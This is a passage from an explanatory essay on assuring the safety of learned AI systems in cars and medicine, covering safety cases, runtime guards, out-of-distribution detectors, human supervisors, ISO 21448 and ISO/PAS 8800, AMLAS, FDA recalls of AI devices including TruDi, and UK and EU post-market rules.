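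The comparison with drugs is also weak because a trial of a medical AI system may go out of date much faster than a trial of a drug. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies don't change much from year to year. But a classifier's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, and an update can change its internal numbers.

This doesn't show that every system needs an explanation. Explanations can be wrong, and Rudin's case for models that people can read is weakest for images. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a strong case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who makes the final decision may notice that a patient is unlike those the system was tested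 on.

### Reliance and trust

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word to use about AI systems. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in the 1980s by pointing out that only trust can be betrayed. Someone who relies on a shelf may be disappointed when it collapses, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems, as they can on a shelf, but can't properly trust them, because the systems have no goodwill towards anyone and can't take responsibility for what they do.

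The distinction matters when something goes wrong. A patient harmed because a sepsis model gave no warning can't sensibly blame the model, but may have been let down by the company that described its accuracy or the hospital that didn't check. But the distinction doesn't help anyone decide how much to rely on the model, because a system incapable of goodwill can be more dependable than a well-meaning person.

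*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) narrows trust in an AI system to trust that it will keep a particular contract, meaning a stated or implied expectation about what it will do. The system is trustworthy if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted only if that ability is what causes the trust. Someone who trusts a classifier because its heatmaps look sensible would trust it just as much if it classified badly, so their trust isn't warranted even if the classifier is good.

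Contracts fit the statistics well because they specify which trials count. "Reads chest X-rays" is too vague to test. With "misses fewer than 5% of pneumonia cases in adults X-rayed on this ward's scanner", a tester knows which patients to sample, and about 60 pneumonia cases in a row without a miss would be enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. The classifier could meet that contract by recognising the scanner, as long as the scanner and the patients stayed the same. But whoever writes the contract has to know which conditions matter, and before Zech and colleagues' study, few people would have thought to mention the metal token in the corner of the X-ray.

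## How safety is argued when behaviour cannot be fully predicted

A clean test record can't rule out rare but serious faults, so engineers who want to use a system somewhere dangerous need other grounds for relying on it. In industries such as rail, aerospace and nuclear power, they usually set out those grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument normally depends on a good understanding of how the system works, which engineers lack for learned systems. Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from a British defence laboratory, points out that autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to situations nobody anticipated, which also makes it hard to be confident about what they will do.

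### Why ordinary software assurance breaks down

To check conventional safety software, engineers specify what the program should do for every input, then trace each requirement to the design and code that meet it. In its study for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard explains that neither step works for a learned system, because nobody can specify the right output for every possible image or identify which numbers in a trained network meet a given requirement. An inspector could therefore read the whole design and still not know whether it was right.

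Test results also prove less about a neural network than about a conventional program. Suppose a conventional program opens a relief valve when the pressure passes 100 units. A tester who has read the code can try 99, 100 and 101 and be confident about 50. But a neural network's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, as when invisible changes to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence about similar images, and Adelard notes that defects can occur far from the borderline cases that a tester would normally check.

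Retraining a network to correct a fault can change its behaviour on any input, including those it used to get right, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug in conventional software can often show that the change affects only a few functions. Even reordering the training data can make a significant difference. The developer therefore has to repeat all the tests after every correction.

The UK nuclear sector expects evidence that the developers of safety software followed good practice throughout, and that independent assessors have examined the result. Adelard thinks AI weakens both kinds of evidence. Good practice for AI is still unsettled, and following it doesn't remove faults as reliably as it does in conventional software. Assessors can do little with a trained model except test it.

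Adelard concludes that AI components can't currently reach the reliability of conventional software, but it doesn't rule out using them at nuclear sites. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and AI may remove more risk than it adds, for example by letting a robot enter an area that is dangerous for people.

### Trusting the learned part, or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two strategies. The "trustworthiness" strategy looks for evidence that the learned part itself behaves well, using careful training data, stress tests and mathematical analysis. The "dependability" strategy relies on the learned part as little as possible and surrounds it with guards, simpler components that check what it does and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay close to the second,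 though they think practical systems will need some of both. (Bloomfield also works for Adelard, so the agreement between the two sources isn't independent confirmation.)

The second strategy works very well when a simple rule can define what is safe. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The safety argument then depends on those two systems, so it holds even if the AI that flies the aircraft behaves unpredictably.

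Engineers can sometimes also cap a system's output so that every possible value is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator with the same cap would be equally safe. The developer still has to show that the AI is useful enough to justify including it.

### A worked guard: emergency braking

A driverless car is harder to guard because no fixed boundary separates safe driving from unsafe driving. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A radar measures the distance $d$ to whatever is in front of the car and the speed $v$ at which the gap is closing. If the object is stationary, the brakes take $t$ seconds to respond, and the car then slows at a rate $a$, a simplified rule is to brake when

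$$d \le vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the guard has to act when the object is about 62 metres away. An engineer can check this calculation for every speed. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for this kind of guard in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

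But the guard is crude. Suppose the main software correctly identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The radar detects only an obstruction, so the guard brakes hard, and the car behind may run into the braking car. The guard also covers only one kind of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. Emergency braking would hardly have helped with the school buses either, since Waymo's cars drove past them without hitting anything.

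Bloomfield and Rushby propose reducing the harsh braking by adding a layer between the main software and the emergency brake. This layer could use AI to detect the unidentified object earlier and change lanes. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which one system runs the plant efficiently, another intervenes if conditions start to drift, and a third shuts the plant down. The middle layer is there to make emergency shutdowns rare, so it doesn't have to guarantee safety.

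### When the guard needs the same perception

A more capable guard could check every planned movement against a model of the surroundings that includes the positions of other vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. Engineers can build and verify such a guard by conventional methods, but the model of the surroundings comes from the car's perception software, which uses machine learning. If that software misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a movement that would hit them.

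The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows that perception can fail even when the sensors work. The test car's radar detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. The classification then switched between "vehicle" and "other", before becoming "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because of these changes, the tracking software never predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. A guard that used the same tracks would also have failed to predict it.

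Engineers could give the guard its own sensors, or different software for interpreting the shared ones. This probably helps, but it is hard to say by how much. If $A$ is a failure of the main perception system and $B$ a failure of the guard's, the chance that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose the main system and the guard each fail in one scene in 10,000. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail in one scene in 100 million. But scenes that are hard for one system are often hard for the other. If the guard fails in one in ten of the scenes where the main system fails, both fail in one scene in 100,000, a thousand times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

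Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to show that such failures are independent. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them along the road. Two perception systems from different teams might well both fail in a case like this, because neither team's training data is likely to include anything similar.

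### Limiting the operating conditions

If engineers can't guard a system in every situation, they can restrict its use to situations where a guard works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. They also propose several emergency guards for a car, each suited to narrow conditions such as dense traffic or open highway, with a simple detector to choose among them.

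A limit is useful only if something can check that the system is within it. Adelard gives the example of an object detector that works only in certain lighting. "Adequate light" is easy to write in a specification but may be hard to judge automatically from a picture. It can be easier to install lamps and measure the light directly. Waymo's experience was similar, in that a rule keeping cars off all freeways was much easier to enforce than one keeping them away from floods.

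Tighter limits also reduce the benefit of using a system. An operator could restrict it to tested inputs, but people usually want AI because it can handle untested ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to let the system operate in a wide range of conditions and add a detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Some detectors examine the input, and others use the network's internal activity or the confidence score that comes with its answer.

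Adelard is sceptical both of detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs and of those that use confidence scores. The first kind learns what counts as familiar from the training data, so it can be unreliable where that data has gaps. A confidence score usually comes from the same network as the answer, and Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Some detection methods also make the main system less accurate. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors and recommends working out in advance what would happen if one missed something.

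D3M, the alarm based on disagreement between models, caught most of the shifted batches of lymph-node slides but missed many of the heart-disease ones. It also needs a batch of cases, whereas a car has to detect a single strange scene as it happens.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. In an invented example, one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those along with 5% of ordinary inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it will catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 57 will be genuine. If every alarm stops a car or calls a doctor, people will soon want to turn the detector off.

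Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about perception software that predicts what its sensors should register next and treats a large error as a warning. If a vehicle it has been tracking suddenly disappears, the software can infer that something is hiding the vehicle, keep it in the model, and have the car slow down or change lanes. This design might have helped the Waymo car that stopped following a police officer's signal once traffic hid the officer. But if the software can't detect white trucks against clouds, it will predict an empty road, the sensor readings will seem to match, and it will register no error until the car crashes.

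### Fallbacks and human supervisors

An alarm helps only if there is something safe to do next. A face-recognition system that controls a door can fall back on keeping it shut, and designers can bias the system towards refusing entry. A car has no equally good option, since stopping can block traffic or an ambulance.

Fallbacks are easiest to provide when nobody has to act on the output immediately. If an AI system proposes a design for a component, engineers can test it in a conventional simulation and discard it if it fails. Adelard points out that a system used this way could be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, as long as the check reliably identifies the good designs.

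When there is no automatic fallback, developers often rely on a person to take over. That person has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act in time. According to Adelard, supervisors stop watching closely if the system is nearly always right, and start ignoring even genuine alarms if it raises many false ones. Some wrong outputs also look plausible, so even an attentive supervisor would not notice them.

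Adelard gives no error rates for supervisors, but individual cases support its concerns. The NTSB's investigation found that the safety driver in the Uber test car had been looking at a phone shortly before the crash. In Austin, a remote worker had time to answer a Waymo car's query about a school bus but gave the wrong answer. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

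Human supervision can still be useful despite these cases. A doctor who reads an X-ray alongside a classifier has time, training and other information about the patient, while the supervisor of a moving car may have a few seconds. Adelard thinks having a person approve the important decisions is the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites. But companies often adopt AI to handle more cases or employ less skilled staff, and either can take away the time or knowledge a supervisor needs. A company can also use the supervisor mainly as somebody to blame. A safety case that relies on a supervisor should therefore include evidence from realistic trials of how often supervisors catch the relevant errors.

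### Known and unknown scenarios

The guards and fallbacks described so far can protect against some faults that nobody has identified. For example, an emergency brake can respond to an obstacle no matter why the main software missed it. But a safety case also has to address how many unidentified faults remain and how much harm they might do.

The car industry's standard for this is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed circuit or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. These occur when a "triggering condition" exposes a "functional insufficiency", meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. In the case of the hidden police officer, the insufficiency was that the software didn't always keep following an instruction,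 and the triggering condition was traffic that blocked the view. The standard also covers remote assistance where it could create a hazard.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups. The examples below assume that Waymo hadn't anticipated the hidden officer before the collision.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light that the car reliably stops for | A flooded lane on a fast road, after the San Antonio incident |
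| Unknown | An odd scene nobody has tested, which the car would handle well | A police officer hidden by traffic, before the May 2026 collision |

Developers try to shrink the group of unknown and unsafe scenarios by searching for them. Once found, a scenario is known, but it remains unsafe until developers improve the system or restrict its use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes using AI to generate difficult scenes for a robot. The search found, for example, that dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point could cause trouble. The study counts a robot that runs out of time as unsafe, on the assumption that a stuck robot may move back and forth and hit something. Some of the failures it found might therefore cause no harm.

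No search can show that there are no unknown unsafe scenarios, and ISO 21448 doesn't require this. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard instead requires developers to set a limit on the remaining risk, test the known scenarios, and use methods such as long-term fleet testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is also within the limit. They then write an argument for release. Once the cars are in use, the company has to keep monitoring them, which includes checking whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

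The standard's own example is an emergency brake that might activate for no reason. It limits such false braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive $M$ kilometres a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

With invented figures of 1 trillion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, $B$ is 5 million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, the developers would need about 15 million kilometres of representative driving without false braking to show, with 95% confidence, that the brake meets the limit. The standard can deal with unknown triggers because the developers don't need to know what might cause false braking.

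As with other test records, the result still holds only if test driving resembles real use, and the distances required become impractical for more automated cars. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance and found that none could fully replace road testing.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS add

ISO 21448 applies to systems that use machine learning, but it isn't mainly about how to build them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers that in more detail. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following ISO/PAS 8800 first construct the safety argument and set requirements for the AI, then prepare the data and train the model. This order makes them decide what the evidence has to show before they have a test score to defend. They also use insufficiencies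 found during operation to set new requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 is easiest to apply when the AI has a narrow job. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Because that system has no complex sensors, the study could leave out ISO 21448 and combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 alone.

Safety arguments for driverless cars have a serious gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI. This is very hard, because the acceptable error rate depends on how long errors last, whether they occur together, and what the rest of the car does about them. A pedestrian detector that misses somebody for a fiftieth of a second may do no harm, but missing them for two seconds may kill them. By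 February 2026, ISO had listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component, and the method isn't specific to cars. The method's six stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. Each stage has a template for the argument, so an assessor can see, for example, which claims about the training data need evidence.

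A template can't supply the evidence, however. Under York's separate guidance on *Identifying machine learning deviations*, developers should look for ways a learned component might depart from its requirements in use, but the "Practical guidance" entry contains only the words "To be determined".

### Do safety cases create false confidence?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they have a motive to collect evidence in its favour and stop looking when they have enough. A safety case with hundreds of linked claims can look thorough even if the whole argument depends on one bad assumption.

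People working on a safety case may assume from the start that the system is safe, as has happened in conventional engineering. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that people working on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

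The objection is stronger for AI. A safety case normally includes a claim that its authors have identified all the important hazards, and Adelard says the opacity of a trained model undermines that claim. Someone could complete every part of an AMLAS template for a chest X-ray classifier without considering that it might recognise which hospital an image came from.

A written safety argument, or safety case, gives critics something specific to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to try to defeat the case, and to accept it only if no credible new information would overturn it. That standard is very demanding for a learned system, but the method is still useful when a case falls short of it, because unexpected behaviour can show which claim was wrong.

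Suppose a company argues that its car won't illegally pass a school bus because the software will either recognise the bus's signals or ask a remote worker, who will answer correctly. In Austin, a worker answered wrongly, which contradicts the last part of that argument. Better bus recognition might mean fewer questions, but the company would still need new evidence about the workers, or a car that waits when the worker's answer conflicts with its sensors. The company couldn't tell what to fix from a statement that the car handles thousands of buses a week safely.

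This reply works only if the company revises the argument and lets someone independent examine it. Adelard recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new hazard analysis, such as a change in the system or new evidence about how it fails. A company that waits until after an incident to decide has an incentive to call the incident a one-off. Outsiders also need to see the claims to challenge them, but for Waymo's recalls the public has had only short descriptions of the defects.

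## How regulators deal with faults that appear in use

A company has an incentive to treat an unexpected failure as a one-off, so regulators set rules for what happens after a product goes on sale. These rules cover post-market monitoring (collecting evidence of how a product performs and fails in use), which failures a company must report, and who can make it fix them. Medical devices are the best case to examine because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports and recalls for more than a thousand devices that use AI.

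### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance doesn't require a trial that follows patients forward in time. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices with less testing had more recalls. They matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the agency's public summaries to sort the devices by how their makers had tested them.

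Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a recall, so one underlying problem could be counted several times.

| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Function delayed or lost | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
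| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year.

Short follow-up also inflates the 43%, because a device cleared in 2023 had little time to have a late recall. The study's survival estimates allow for this, and the risk is still highest in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

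Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. However, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link among 903 devices. Those with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time, but the 95% credible interval runs from 16% lower to about 250% higher. They also counted only 43 recalled devices, though their data ended a few months earlier.

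Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that these companies' devices are more widely used, so more people can notice a fault.

### Why recall counts don't measure learned faults

The study's categories don't separate faults in the learned model from other faults. A network that relies on a shortcut could cause a "diagnostic or measurement error", but so could a faulty sensor or a bug that attaches a result to the wrong patient. The manufacturers attributed the causes themselves, and the researchers had no way to test the models.

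Some faults in learned models never lead to a recall. The study left out software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company could retrain a model to remove a shortcut without the fix being counted. Faults in the original Epic Sepsis Model couldn't be counted either, because hospitals used it without FDA clearance.

A recall also requires somebody to notice a problem, so the 94% of devices with no recall include an unknown number with undetected faults.

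### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. In 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the three years or so before this change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. None of the reports in either period is confirmed.

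According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas. According to one lawsuit, the product was "arguably safer" before the change, and according to another, Acclarent's president wanted AI in it as a marketing tool.

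Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right about what the reports can prove. If surgeons perform $N$ operations with a device, something goes wrong in a share $p$ of them, and people report a share $r$ of those problems, the expected number of reports is

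$$R = N\,p\,r$$

Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. The device may have become nine times as dangerous, but tripling both the number of operations ($N$) and the reporting rate ($r$) would produce the same increase with no change in the risk per operation ($p$). The FDA's reports don't include $N$ or $r$, and publicity about AI or a lawsuit could easily raise $r$.

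Even if TruDi did become more dangerous, the learned part may not be responsible. Acclarent described that part as software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points chosen by the doctor. Most reported errors concerned the position of the instrument. A navigation system also has to track the instrument and line up the scan with the patient's head, and a fault in either could put the instrument in the wrong place on the screen. The surgeon could also have made a mistake.

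### What a useful report would record

To trace an injury to a model, investigators would need at least the following:

- the software and model versions, and whether the AI function was on
- the scan and other inputs that the system received
- what it showed the surgeon, and when
- where the instrument really was, perhaps from a later scan or the injury itself
- the number of operations with each version, including those in which nothing went wrong

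If the model is a fixed one, engineers could use the first three items to replay the operation and then run the same inputs through the older software. If only the new version put the artery in the wrong place, that would be strong evidence of a fault in the update. Investigators would still have to work out whether a correct picture would have led the surgeon to act differently.

The last item lets investigators convert the number of reports into a rate and compare versions, provided that people are equally likely to report problems with each.

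Reported faults are easier to check in some devices. Reuters also quotes an FDA report alleging that Sonio Detect, which labels ultrasound pictures of a fetus, attached labels to the wrong body parts. Someone with the saved picture and label can check whether the label is wrong, but can't tell from them which cue caused the error.

### The rules in late 2026

American, British and European law all make the manufacturer mainly responsible for finding faults. The table compares current American and British rules with the British recommendations and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), whose duties for medical devices don't yet apply in practice.

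| Rules | Who must look for faults | What triggers a report | Who can order a change | How someone checks a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA, though companies start most recalls themselves | Company tests it, and the FDA reviews significant changes unless a pre-agreed plan covers them |
| UK, current | Manufacturer | Serious incident, or a significant rise in lesser ones | The medicines and devices regulator | Company, plus an approved body for higher-risk devices |
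| UK, recommended | Manufacturer, with defined duties for hospitals | Falling performance and emerging risks as well | The same regulator, with stronger powers | Pre-agreed plans and continuous monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Manufacturer, partly using data from hospitals | Serious incident, with a narrower rule for medical devices | National authorities | Outside body reassesses substantial changes that weren't planned in advance |

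In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an event to the FDA, or five working days if the event needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors don't have to report anything.

These triggers suit a broken part better than a model with a known error rate. Suppose the FDA clears a classifier that misses 10% of cancers, and at one hospital it starts missing 20%. No single miss is evidence of a malfunction, since the company said there would be some. In 20 cancer cases, the hospital should expect four misses instead of two, but a classifier working normally would miss four or more about 13% of the time. With 100 cases, 20 misses would be very hard to explain by chance. Somebody therefore has to pool results from many patients, and find out which of them had cancer, before there is anything to report.

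American law also lets a company get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application. At the end of 2024 the agency finalised what TechTarget describes as non-binding guidance on the process.

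Such a plan can get a repair to patients quickly, but it depends on good tests, which have to include cases that the old version got right and images from hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

The FDA closes a recall once it is satisfied that the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall can stay open after patients are no longer exposed to the fault, and the FDA can close one without proof that a retrained model works everywhere.

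In the United Kingdom, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their medical devices and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Patients and staff can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, but Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many clinicians don't know it covers AI devices.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, set up a National Commission to recommend new rules. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) summarises the commission's report, published on 10 September. New models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation after performing well on real patients. Monitoring would continue throughout a device's use, and the public could search for adverse incidents involving it.

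HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a proposed process for manufacturers to report a decline in performance without waiting for an injury. This may be the most useful recommendation for dealing with hidden faults. The Commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and contracts that state who is responsible for controlling each risk. It is concerned that many AI products reach the market as Class I, the lowest-risk class, on their makers' own declaration.

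It also recommends change plans like the American ones. At a meeting in March 2026, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked what performance data a regulator could see through such a plan, and agreed to consider building monitoring into it (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Monitoring would address a weakness in the plans by making companies check each update on real patients as well as on their chosen test data.

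The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but no law changed immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on change plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. On enforcement, the government has agreed only that the MHRA should explore additional powers, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. A separate health bill could let the MHRA license devices directly instead of relying on approved bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

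Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Providers must therefore look for faults rather than wait for complaints. Makers of medical devices can do this as part of the monitoring that EU medical device law already requires.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident once it finds that its system was, or is reasonably likely to have been, the cause, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents. The provider must then investigate, but it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause before it has informed the authorities.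 This rule would help investigators in a case like TruDi, since an update can erase the behaviour they need to reproduce.

For medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report injuries and deaths under medical device law, which sets its own deadlines and also requires them to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. The AI Act's main additions for these devices are therefore Article 72, on post-market monitoring, and the requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs.

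In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 Act puts medical devices in the second group if an outside body must assess them.

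White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement mainly concerns Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to them. However, they cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect on medical devices before August 2028.

It may also be unclear which devices count. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, an industry group, has told the European Commission that its draft guidelines could create legal uncertainty about devices that combine learned software with ordinary rules. TruDi appears to be such a device.

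### Approval or monitoring?

According to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon argues that rules designed for products like hip replacements don't suit products that "learn", "adapt" and "drift" after authorisation. He is only partly right, because most authorised models stay fixed between updates, though their inputs can still drift.

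There are good reasons to collect more of the evidence during use. No developer can test a classifier at every hospital before release, and patients who could benefit from a good system go without it while it waits for approval. At an FDA meeting on generative AI, Yujan Shrestha of the consultancy Innolitics proposed lighter pre-release requirements for developers who monitor their products thoroughly. This would give developers a commercial reason to look for faults.

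The cost is that patients are exposed to faults that nobody has found. Suppose a fault harms a share $p$ of patients and staff recognise a share $d$ of those failures. For a 95% chance that they recognise at least one, the system has to treat about $3/(dp)$ patients. By then, the expected number of patients harmed is

$$p \times \frac{3}{dp} = \frac{3}{d}$$

If staff recognise every failure, about three patients will have been harmed, whether the fault affects one patient in 100 or one in 10,000. If they recognise only one failure in ten, about 30 will have been harmed. One recognised failure may also not be enough to prompt an investigation. Early access is therefore much safer when errors are obvious, as with a mislabelled ultrasound picture, than when they look like ordinary missed diagnoses.

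Supervision under an L-plate scheme could raise $d$, but only if someone checks the system's answers against the truth. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, says in the MHRA's announcement that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that the shift could benefit patients only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring, and warns that a model's performance can decline for months before anyone notices. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff, though the US health department said it was trying to increase capacity.

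American hospitals want manufacturers to do more of the monitoring. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, based on a device's risk, and to address infrastructure barriers. The association argues that hospitals have trouble finding flaws in a black-box model, MedTech Dive reports. Industry groups quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* say new rules are unnecessary because manufacturers' existing duties to handle complaints, collect feedback and control faulty products are enough.

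The manufacturers' position depends on users noticing faults, but users can't complain about a cue they can't see. A company could handle every complaint properly without learning that its classifier recognises hospitals. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed retesting devices periodically, without hospitals having to see the company's code or the company having to see patients' data. It also proposes monitoring the real outputs of devices whose behaviour is inherently unpredictable. Periodic tests could catch a decline in performance that produced no complaints, as long as the test cases were updated to reflect changes in the hospital's patients and equipment.

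In Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers behind the recall study, calls for either proper human studies before release or approvals that expire unless the evidence shows that the devices work. Expiry has an advantage over an ordinary monitoring duty, because a company that collects no evidence loses its approval without the regulator having to find a fault first. But expiry could take a useful device off the market if a small company can't afford the study, and the regulator would need enough staff to read the results.
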